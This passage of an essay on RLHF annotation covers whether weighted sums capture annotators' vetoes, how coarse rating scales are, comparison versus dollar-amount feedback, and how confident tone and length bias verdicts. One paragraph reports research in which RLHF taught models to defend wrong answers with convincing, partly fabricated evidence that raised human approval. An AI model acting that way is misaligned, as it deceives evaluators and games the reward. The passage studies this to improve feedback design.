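Suppose an annotator scores a health chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 for safety and for clarity, and passes an answer only if both scores are at least 3. She never makes a mistake, and all 25 combinations of scores are equally common. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the weighted sum that fits her verdicts best is

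predicted verdict = 0.36 + 0.18 × (safety + clarity − 6)

The formula predicts a pass when the result is above one half, which happens when the two scores add up to at least 7. The table shows her verdicts and marks those that differ from the formula's predictions.

| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 | Clarity 4 | Clarity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 5 | Fail | Fail (formula: pass) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
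| Safety 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Safety 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass (formula: fail) | Pass | Pass |
| Safety 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail (formula: pass) |
| Safety 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The formula gets 22 of the 25 cases right, although it contains no part of her rule. One of its three mistakes is serious, because it passes an answer that is very clear but not safe enough.

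Even these mistakes can disappear if good qualities tend to occur together. If the two scores never differ by more than one point, only 13 of the combinations remain, and a weighted sum fitted to them reproduces every verdict. Cues are often correlated outside the laboratory. None of the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth classified had unrelated cues, whereas most of the laboratory studies did.

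The same thing happens with graded judgments. An annotator might score every answer by the weaker of its two qualities, so that strength in one never makes up for weakness in the other. A weighted sum would still have a correlation of 0.86 with her scores across the 25 combinations, and 0.98 across the 13. The corrected figure for real experts, 0.92, lies between the two, so it doesn't rule out judges who never trade one quality off against another.

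A weighted sum does well here because each cue affects the judgment in only one direction. More safety can help an answer or make no difference, but it never counts against it. Dawes (1972) notes in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that researchers normally code their cues to have this one-way relation to the outcome. The exact weights then matter little. With two uncorrelated cues that vary equally, weights of 2 and 1 give scores that correlate 0.95 with those from equal weights. Dawes argues that even sums with random weights can outperform human judges.

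A weighted sum fits very poorly when a cue's effect reverses partway through its range. If someone likes answers of medium length and dislikes short and long ones equally, the best weight for length is zero, and the sum predicts none of the effect of length. A good fit is therefore evidence against large reversals, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a person has a threshold or a veto.

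A veto is especially easy to miss because a formula that leaves it out can still match the annotator's judgments 99% of the time if the veto applies to only one answer in a hundred.

### Do people really add things up?

Some evidence suggests that people do lean towards adding. In a 1965 experiment that Dhami and Mumpower describe, people learned to predict a number from two cues, one with a straight-line relation to the number and one with a curved relation. They learned to use the straight-line cue better, even when they were told which was which, although being told helped them use the curved one. A later experiment found that people also have trouble consistently applying what they know about curved relations. An expert might therefore follow a real rule unevenly, and part of the rule would then look like inconsistency.

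People also simplify, and formulas fitted to their judgments contain about three cues on average, even when more are available. The limit of about four interacting variables doesn't explain this, because it doesn't apply to separate cues. Dhami and a colleague described the bail judges' decisions with simple rules in which a single cue could determine the decision. Hammond later regretted emphasizing weighted sums so much, since the lens model doesn't require them.

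Trying more complicated formulas doesn't settle the question either. Ogilvie compared several kinds in a dissertation and found that formulas with combinations of cues fitted most judges best. But the combinations followed no pattern across judges, so some may have been due to chance. A formula based on cut-offs was more accurate under some conditions but not better overall.

The possible methods are easier to tell apart with many cases on which they give different answers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes. They compared a full weighted sum with six simpler methods, and the full sum best described only 40% of participants.

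This is good evidence that a single formula doesn't suit everyone, but weaker evidence for cut-offs. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which a machine can represent as a weighted sum with the other eight weights set to zero.

### Watching people look things up

Another approach is to record how people reach a decision, which psychologists call *process tracing*. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes several ways to do this. Researchers can track people's eye movements, record them thinking aloud, or note which envelopes they open when each piece of information is in its own envelope on a board.

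Suppose someone looking for an apartment can't pay more than $1,500 a month. She would open the rent envelope for every apartment, then ignore the other envelopes for any that cost too much. Someone computing a weighted sum would normally open every envelope. The psychologist Amos Tversky built a theory of choice, *elimination by aspects*, around this kind of screening. A person picks an attribute, usually an important one, drops every option that is unsatisfactory on it, and repeats with another attribute until one option is left.

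The record shows when a person stopped looking but not why. If rent has a large enough weight, an expensive apartment's other features may be unable to make up for its price, so someone who is adding up points can stop early too. Having people think aloud can help show which method they are using, but Slovic and colleagues report that other psychologists doubted whether people know what affects their judgments.

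A fitted formula may reveal little about changes in how people decide. In one experiment, researchers recorded what people said as they chose apartments from sets of different sizes, and fitted a weighted sum to the choices. They expected the sum to predict less accurately when people stopped weighing every attribute and turned to simpler rules. People's use of the attributes changed as expected, but the researchers found no drop in accuracy.

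Whether people rate options or choose between them also affects how they decide. Marcy (1990), in *Accountability of the Decision Maker*, found that, compared with people who only had to choose, people who had to rate options searched for information more as one would expect of someone weighing everything. Billings and Scherer, in *The effects of response mode and importance on decision-making strategies*, found strong effects of the same kind on every measure they used. They warn against using policy-capturing results, which usually come from ratings, to draw conclusions about choices.

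That warning matters for chatbots because developers rely heavily on comparisons. Experts' ratings may fit a weighted sum partly because rating encourages people to consider every quality. An annotator who only has to pick the better of two answers may be more likely to reject one for a single fault and read no further. Asking her to rate both answers first would add detail to her verdict, but it might also change it.

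### Do people know their own weights?

If people could state their weights accurately, developers wouldn't need to infer them from hundreds of judgments. In early research, Hammond's clinicians could not say accurately how much weight they gave each cue. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that the correlation between stated and fitted weights has typically been between 0.40 and 0.70.

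The psychologists Reilly and Doherty suspected that people know more than they can put into numbers. They showed participants several sets of fitted weights and asked which set was theirs, instead of asking them to state their weights. Dhami and Mumpower report that participants were quite successful. This suggests that some of people's apparent ignorance of their own weights is difficulty expressing them, like the robot owner's difficulty in pushing an arm cleanly. But recognition can be an easy test, because someone who knows only that she cares most about price can pick out her own weights if everyone else cares most about something else.

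Part of the mismatch may also come from the fitted weights. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, a 1982 experiment with 14 people, varied how strongly the cues were correlated. The ordinary weights stayed about the same, but the standardised weights, which researchers often use to compare cues, changed significantly. If a researcher compares stated weights with standardised ones, a person can appear to have misjudged her own weights just because the mix of cases was different.

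Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge than most earlier studies. After making their choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Leaving out people who had used a single attribute lowered these figures by only about 0.05. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction of the correlation was 0.44.

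Other people who saw the same choices did clearly worse at describing the chooser's weights, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that participants weren't just inferring their weights from their own choices. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone uses a full weighted sum, so an accurate description of a different method would not have matched their formula.

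These results may still be better than developers should expect from annotators, because the researchers gave participants a short, fixed list of attributes and told them at the outset to pay attention to how they made their choices.

People also knew less about their method than about their weights. When asked whether they had used each of three shortcuts, only 35% to 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

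### What to ask besides weights

Asking people for weights therefore seems more promising than the older studies suggested. Modest errors in the weights needn't do much harm, since their exact values matter so little. Leaving out a quality or getting its direction wrong is a more serious mistake.

But the question assumes that the person has weights to state. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, note that the importance of a single cue can be difficult or impossible to assess if people don't combine cues by adding them. For the annotator with the pass-or-fail rule, raising safety from 2 to 3 changes the verdict only if the answer is clear enough, so no single number describes how much safety matters to her.

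If developers asked her for weights anyway, she would probably say that safety and clarity matter equally. The fitted formula also weights them equally, so she would appear to understand her own judgments perfectly. But the machine would still pass the clear answer that isn't safe enough. The same could happen if she divided points between the two qualities in a rubric.

The developers would do better to ask her first whether some score on one quality would make her reject an answer regardless of its other scores. Since people often misdescribe how they judge, the developers should then check her reply with a few cases on which a rule and a weighted sum disagree. Two answers would be enough to expose the problem here, one with 2 for safety and 5 for clarity and the other with those scores reversed, but a random sample of real answers might include neither.

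## Ratings and choices that leave out how much better

The annotator with the pass-or-fail rule scored safety and clarity from 1 to 5 and never made a mistake. Real annotators use such scales much less precisely. Developers can instead ask them to choose between two answers, which is easier, but a choice doesn't record how much better one answer is. So an annotator who notices everything and knows exactly what she wants can still fail to convey it through ratings or choices.

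### About six levels on one scale

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collects experiments in which people identified items that varied in only one way. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone, gave the number assigned to it and then learned the right answer. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six pitches apart.

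| What people judged | Most information conveyed | Levels they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 bits | about 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 bits | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 bits | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 bits | about 10 |

Stretching the range of pitches about twentyfold hardly changed the limit on pitch, so poor hearing doesn't explain it. When people judged the pointer's position, they conveyed the same amount of information whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions that occurred. A 100-point scale for chatbot answers might therefore convey little more than a seven-point one.

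People convey more information when items vary in several ways, but each extra dimension adds less than it would alone. In the largest experiment Miller describes, tones varied in six ways, with five possible values for each, and listeners gave six separate ratings. Together the ratings conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to tell about 150 tones apart. That is 1.2 bits per dimension, barely more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can convey. So separate ratings for safety, clarity and warmth would probably convey more than one overall rating, but each might be quite coarse.

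The six-level limit for tones may not apply to chatbot answers, and some people far exceed it even for tones. Miller mentions musicians with absolute pitch who can identify 50 or 60 notes. He had no explanation for their ability, so it is hard to know whether an experienced annotator could develop a similar one.

### Judging each item against the last

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, propose that people don't compare each item with a fixed scale in memory. Instead, they judge how much it differs from the previous item and start from the previous answer:

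rating = previous rating + (perceived difference ÷ size of one step) + random error

If someone has just told them the correct rating of the previous item, they start from that. Otherwise they start from their own.

The idea fits how well people notice differences. Stewart and colleagues had 120 students identify tones from sets of six, eight or ten. The students mistook the direction of change from the previous tone in only 1.2% of responses, and with ten tones they were right more than 98% of the time when a tone was immediately repeated. Yet their answers conveyed only 1.3 to 1.5 bits on average, enough to distinguish about two or three levels.

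In a second experiment, 19 students occasionally received false feedback that was one step off. Their next response moved about 0.57 of a step in the same direction, even though the feedback contained no information about the new tone. The theory predicts a full step, so the students probably relied partly on something else, such as their memory of earlier tones.

Annotators rarely learn the correct rating, because usually there isn't one. Suppose four answers deserve 4, 3, 4 and 2, and the annotator mistakenly gives the first one 5. If she then judges every difference correctly, she rates them 5, 4, 5 and 3, each one point too high. If answers need a 3 to pass, the last one passes when it should fail. Drift like this does more damage to a threshold than to a tradeoff, because a tradeoff depends only on differences.

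Stewart and colleagues simulated this situation with ten tones. When they removed the feedback, the information that responses conveyed about the tone fell from 1.23 to 0.73 bits. The previous response then predicted the current one slightly better than the tone did. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people sorted tones into low and high. People could have done this easily by remembering one boundary, but they were highly accurate only when comparing the tone with the previous one was enough to determine the answer.

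A later paper by other researchers, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, presents two experiments as evidence against the theory. Other critics found that people become more accurate after a large jump between tones, and Stewart concedes in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that his model underestimates this effect. People also seem to keep some long-term memory of a scale, since their judgments on one day lean towards the scale they used the day before. Drift in annotators' ratings is still a prediction from experiments on simple sensations, which developers could test by showing the same answer at several points in a session. If ratings do drift, developers could show a few answers with agreed scores next to each new one, to give the annotator a fixed point of comparison.

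### When ratings and rankings disagree

Annotators who rate language models' answers agree only roughly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators independently scored each answer from 1 to 5. They had a written rubric, a model answer worth 5 points and half an hour of training. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time and differed by more 17.1% of the time. They often agreed on which answers were poor, but less often on which were very good. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports 68% agreement between two annotators with five labels, and relies on a two-way distinction instead for its main results. Some of this disagreement may come from different standards rather than imprecise use of the scale.

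Ratings can also contradict rankings. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both for the same pairs of answers and found that the preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the rankings about 60% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be ties rather than reversals, because two answers can receive the same rating even when one is slightly better. If different people did the rating and the ranking, some of the disagreement also comes from differences between people.

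The annotators' explanations suggest that they also pay attention to different things in each format. People who ranked answers explained how the two differed, and in one case they rejected an answer partly because it sounded "a bit unnatural" next to the other. People who rated answers mainly explained what was good about each one. When one short answer was plainly right and the other plainly wrong, ratings and rankings agreed, and the gap between the ratings was large. So the formats may conflict mostly when the choice is close or when each answer is better in a different way, which are also the cases that reveal most about a tradeoff.

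The conflict isn't always so severe. *EuroExec* (2026) tests language models on decisions that executives face, and its evaluators both ranked answers and scored them against a rubric. The rankings and rubric scores were positively correlated, and they matched each other better than either matched a checklist of specific requirements. But similar average ratings can be misleading. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes that two answers often receive them even though individual annotators prefer different ones.

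### A slider between two options

People can indicate how much better one option is without rating each option separately. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues replaced the choice between two robot paths with a slider. Users move the slider towards the better path, and move it further when the difference is larger. Simulations and two user studies suggested that robots learn more effectively from the slider than from choices.

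Suppose one path keeps a mug lower and another keeps it more upright. A choice between them shows which advantage matters more. A slider also shows how much more, since a position just past the middle means the two matter about equally and a position at the far end means one matters much more. A choice can convey at most one bit, whereas the pointer experiments suggest that people can convey about three bits with a position on a line. That is a generous estimate for a slider, because people in those experiments were reporting something they could see, while a slider user has to turn a feeling about two paths into a position.

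Even precise slider ratings can't be compared without a common unit. If one person moves the slider all the way because the robot spilled a drink, and another does so because its arm was slightly slow, the robot can't treat the two ratings as equally important. The problem gets worse when people judge answers to unrelated questions, as chatbot annotators do.

### Two prompts, one set of labels

Suppose developers must choose between two versions of a chatbot that differ on two prompts. One is a question about history, and version B gets a date wrong. The other comes from someone whose mother has died, and version A's reply is cold. Everyone agrees which answer to each prompt is better, but a homework service and a bereavement charity disagree about how much each difference matters.

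| | History question | Bereaved user | Better version overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison label | A | B | Cannot tell |
| Homework service | A, by 10 points | B, by 1 point | A, by 9 points |
| Bereavement charity | A, by 1 point | B, by 10 points | B, by 9 points |

Both organisations would give identical labels, so any method that learns only from the labels must recommend the same version to both, which will be wrong for one of them. More labels or more careful annotators don't help. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this argument to prove that no algorithm can always pick the most preferred model from such comparisons alone.

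The proof depends on the developers having to choose between A and B. If training could combine A's date with B's sympathy, the labels would be enough, because the best model would give the better answer to every prompt. Real training seems to make some answers worse while improving others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparison labels without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but the model fit 27% of the examples worse at the end than at the start. This run traded some examples off against others, but a better run might have avoided this.

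### How bad the choice can be

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much worse a model trained on preference data can be than the best available model. They treat a pretrained language model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and further training as changing only which strategy the model uses for which question. There are far more questions than the model can tell apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

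This version of their simplest example uses invented values. The model can't distinguish between three questions in advance, so it has to use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 (a trick) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Assume a trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check carefully | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Checking carefully is the best strategy overall, although it doesn't give the best answer to any one question. Answering directly beats four rival answers, checking carefully beats three, and assuming a trick beats two. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF effectively chooses by this count, so it would pick answering directly.

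Another way of counting might pick careful checking, but that choice could also be wrong. If each carefully checked answer were worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, every comparison would have the same result, and careful checking would have the lowest total of the three.

Their main theorem extends this to every pretrained model and every training method. For each combination, there is some objective on which the best available model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst-case factor is about ten times as large. This holds even if developers have unlimited, error-free comparisons and can ask for new ones during training. But the theorem concerns the worst objective for each model, so it doesn't show how much developers lose on a typical objective.

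Zhao and colleagues suspect that comparisons undervalue *backtracking*, in which a model rechecks its reasoning and tries again. Backtracking helps when the model has made a mistake but wastes the reader's time when it hasn't. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model standing in for the annotator chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. That choice is reasonable when both answers are correct, so the experiment shows how comparisons could start to undervalue backtracking, but not that this leads to a worse model. It also left out cases where the direct answer is wrong and the one with backtracking should be preferred.

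They suggest two ways around the problem. Annotators could call two answers a tie unless one is much better, which works if success is roughly all-or-nothing. Or developers could collect a few judgments of how much better or worse an answer is, such as flags on especially bad answers. According to a known result, the number of these judgments has to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies to keep the loss within a fixed factor. If people can make these judgments accurately, developers may therefore need far fewer of them than comparisons.

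### What would you pay for the better answer?

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to judge in dollars how much better one answer was than another. Annotators saw two answers to a prompt, ranked them, and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because its units have a fixed meaning, so a $5 improvement counts as much as five $1 improvements. On a five-point scale, by contrast, the gap between 1 and 2 may not equal the gap between 4 and 5.

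Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgments. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgments used a reference improvement as the unit instead of a dollar. Annotators said giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing. One annotator gave a normalised value of 6.34 to a full answer about data structures when the alternative was only the error message "#NAME?". A pair of answers that both explained the term "nuclear family" got 0.13.

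Whitfill and Slocum then trained models to match the amounts and compared them with models trained by DPO on the choices alone. Their most direct test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on amounts was right in 92% of those. The researchers had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

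They also trained a full chatbot on the real judgments.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| When the better answer wins on substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| When the better answer wins on style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a standard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

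The chatbot trained on amounts lost some accuracy on style and did a little better on substance, a trade consistent with the amounts annotators gave. The gains are modest, and their size depends heavily on the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point during training. The weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6% with a weaker penalty, and 22.8% and 28.2% with a stronger one. Training on amounts did better each time, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results.

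In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact gap in quality between answers. Training on these gaps produced a 50% higher average score than training on choices, and it did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000. This indicates how much information choices leave out, but people can't supply exact gaps.

### Can people judge amounts reliably?

There is little evidence on whether two people would pay similar sums. Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% "congruence" in a small set of answers that several annotators had judged, but they don't say how closely the amounts matched. The training data can't settle the question because each example came from a single annotator.

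They also found that a model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. They argue that this would not have happened if the amounts were pure noise. But a model trained on noise learns to predict values close to the average, which can produce less squared error than wrong predictions far from the average. The three-prompt experiment is better evidence because it checked the amounts against a separate judgment by the same people.

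A dollar also matters more to some people than to others, so a student and a surgeon may put very different prices on the same correction. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This removes the effect of wealth, but it would also remove a real difference between someone who cares a lot about most errors and someone who hardly cares about any.

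A veto is also a problem because no dollar amount can represent it correctly. If an annotator enters $50 for avoiding a dangerous dose, training treats 51 spelling corrections worth $1 each as more valuable. Judgments of size convey much more about tradeoffs than choices do, but they turn a veto into a tradeoff with a very large dollar value, so the developers would still have to mark vetoes separately.

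The annotators judged differences between two visible answers, which is a reason for hope because the experiments with tones suggest that people judge differences much better than absolute levels. But the annotators still had to put each difference on a scale, and those numbers may drift just as ratings do.

### When disagreement reveals the size

The Bradley–Terry model can recover the size of a difference from how often people choose each answer, but only because annotators are inconsistent. The model assumes that people often pick the worse answer when the gap is small and seldom when it is large. A perfect judge always chooses the better answer, whether the gap is tiny or enormous, so the size of the gap can't be recovered from her labels, even though they are more accurate than anyone else's.

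Inconsistent choices reveal how much better one answer is only if people choose less consistently when the difference is smaller. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer with an obvious spelling mistake to one that gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will prefer a corrected version of each, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two errors similar penalties. People's choices show how easy the difference is to see, which is often a poor guide to how much it matters. If annotators differ in taste, a 60–40 split may show that 60% of them prefer one style, but not how strongly.

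The developers also need to know exactly how the gap in value between two options affects how consistently people choose the better one. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of Bradley–Terry in which the chance of choosing A is A's value divided by the sum of both values. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, people choose A 75% of the time. They also choose A 75% of the time if the values are 0.03 and 0.01, although the gap is 100 times smaller. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for this version, even unlimited noisy choices can lead to a badly chosen model.

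Finally, measuring a large gap between two answers takes many labels. Under the standard formula, a lead of 4.6 points means that 1% of people choose the worse answer, and a lead of 6.9 points means that 0.1% do. With 100 labels, developers would expect one vote for the worse answer in the first case and probably none in the second, which is hardly enough to tell the two gaps apart. Real datasets usually contain only one label per pair. A reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs, but it then has to learn which pairs are similar in importance. Disagreement is therefore better for measuring small differences that people find hard to judge than for measuring serious errors that everybody sees.

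Whitfill and Slocum also object that the amounts in their data didn't follow the bell-like curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. This objection is less convincing because the model uses that curve to describe people's errors on a single pair, not how the true differences vary from one pair to another.

### What perfect feedback leaves open

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of feedback from an ideal teacher. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the teacher knows the true weights, makes no mistakes and can give unlimited answers. Each piece of feedback rules out some weights, and the researchers measure ambiguity by how many possible weights remain.

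An invented example makes their results easier to follow. A woman would rather have her robot go around her rug than cross it, as long as the detour adds no more than 8 metres. In her living room, the shortest detour adds 3 metres.

| Feedback | What it compares | What it shows about the cost of crossing the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Any two routes | Between 7 and 9 metres, if she compares detours of those lengths |
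| Corrections | Two routes from the same starting point | The same, if the robot takes routes that long |
| Demonstrations | The best route with all others from the same starting point | More than 3 metres |
| Emergency stops | Stopping with carrying on along the same route | Only whether it outweighs finishing the trip |

The robot will not learn whether she would accept a detour of 5 metres, however many times she shows it the way around the rug. Comparisons reveal more because they include pairs of bad routes, such as crossing the rug and wandering around for an extra 7 metres. Larian and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops. In their small grid-world example, corrections left the next least ambiguity, followed by demonstrations and then emergency stops.

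The order changes when feedback is scarce. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because a single demonstration shows that one route is better than many others. Comparisons caught up after about 15 to 20 pieces. Corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range of possible weights after 20.

In a room without a rug, however, a robot can't learn anything about rugs even from unlimited comparisons. Larian and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that chooses which environments to teach in before it chooses the feedback. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated environments, holding back ten from each. In the environments it hadn't seen, a robot taught this way made no mistakes that hurt its performance in one set and almost none in the other. When the same amount of feedback was picked at random, mistakes noticeably hurt the robot's performance in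 both sets.

Random comparisons did particularly badly in a world with lava. Two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons gave little information about the most important feature. Emergency stops did better there because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava. None of these experiments involved people, and a real person might not choose consistently between two pointless detours.

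These comparisons were also purely ordinal, yet they showed that crossing the rug is about as bad as 8 metres of travel, because both considerations appeared in the same pair. The history question and the bereaved user never appeared together, since annotators normally compare two answers to one prompt. Developers could instead ask whether an annotator would rather correct the date in one conversation or the cold reply in the other. The three-prompt experiment asked this kind of question when it had people choose which chatbot they preferred overall. That is practical for three prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that choosing between two complete chatbots might take an annotator weeks.

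## Annotators who give one overall verdict on a chatbot's answer

Developers usually ask annotators to compare one pair of answers at a time, because comparing two complete chatbots could take weeks. Even then, a single verdict has to combine accuracy, safety, relevance, length and tone. If annotators check some of these less carefully than others, the reward model will learn the wrong tradeoff between them.

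### Two minutes per pair

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used judgments from 87 people recruited online at $14 an hour. For each judgment, participants saw one of their own earlier ChatGPT questions with two new answers side by side, one of which drew on stored facts about them. The researchers asked only which answer they would prefer overall. Participants chose one of five verdicts, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note. Each person judged 15 pairs in about half an hour, which left at most about two minutes per pair.

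Some projects list what annotators should consider. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave their annotators a guideline that lists seven faults: misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction, factual errors, irrelevance, wrong formatting, refusing a reasonable request, and repetition. Annotators checked two answers for each fault, then gave each answer an overall score based on how happy they would be with it as a user. The guideline sets no weights for the faults and allows other considerations.

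An annotator can look for seven faults one at a time, so the limit of about four interacting variables need not hinder her. Time is a bigger problem. Annotators earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2 minutes 50 seconds. Looking for seven faults in each of two answers takes 14 checks, which leaves about 12 seconds per check, including the time to read both answers and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, as instructed in the guideline.

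Developers also differ in how closely they define the qualities they ask about. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". For *HelpSteer* (2023), by contrast, about 200 annotators received definitions of every rating level for each quality, with some examples.

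### Faults that barely lower the score

Hosking and colleagues also tested how well overall scores reflect specific faults. They gathered 900 texts, mostly written by four language models, that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of annotators checked the texts for ten kinds of fault. A separate group scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum to predict the scores from the faults.

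Six of the ten faults lowered the predicted score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. The annotators who gave the scores were not told to look anything up, and their pay implies that they typically spent less than 85 seconds on a pair. So they may have missed many factual errors rather than forgiven them.

Harmful content had a weight of zero, but this is no evidence that annotators tolerate it. Only about 0.3% of the texts were harmful, and the fitting method, called *lasso*, pulls every weight towards zero, especially for rare faults. In the usual version of the method, for a fault unrelated to the others, the penalty that Hosking and colleagues chose reduces the weight by

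0.01 / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of texts with the fault. At 0.3%, the reduction is about 3.3 points. The average text scored 3.65, so a harmful text could lose only about 2.7 points even if it received the lowest possible score. The fitted weight would still be zero, so this analysis could not have detected a veto on harm even if every annotator had applied one.

The low weight on factual errors needs another explanation. These errors appeared in 6% of the texts, so the method reduced their weight by only about 0.2 points. Refusals were rarer, at 1.9%, and their weight fell by about 0.5 points, but it was still the largest.

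### Errors in confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Annotators checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Style of answer | Annotators marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
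| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. The exact error rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

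A confident tone seems to affect overall scores too. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a few evaluators judged answers over three rounds. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references weren't credible, and they missed some factual errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that native speakers of several languages trust models' answers too much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes research in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated. Human approval rose, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

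*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that seems to conflict with the results of Hosking and colleagues. When annotators rated separate qualities as well as overall quality, their correctness ratings agreed almost perfectly with their overall ratings. The two findings are compatible if annotators care a lot about accuracy but often fail to notice errors. They would then give a confident wrong answer high marks for both correctness and overall quality.

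### Longer answers

Length is the classic example of a superficial feature that influences rewards. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF raised rewards largely by making answers longer. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which were easily influenced by length biases in the preference data.

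Reward models have since changed. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in reward. The reward model scored the longest answer highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Some newer models have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests how often reward models choose the correct solution to a maths problem when that solution is concise and when it is verbose. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models chose correctly 75–85% of the time when it was concise and 56–71% when it was verbose. An adjustment to the models significantly improved three of the four on verbose solutions, with little change on concise ones.

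Removing the influence of length altogether can discard part of the objective. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where people wanted a longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since a thorough answer usually needs more words. Developers want extra length to raise the reward when it adds something useful and lower it when it doesn't, which a fixed bonus or penalty for length can't do.

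### Finding the features behind the labels

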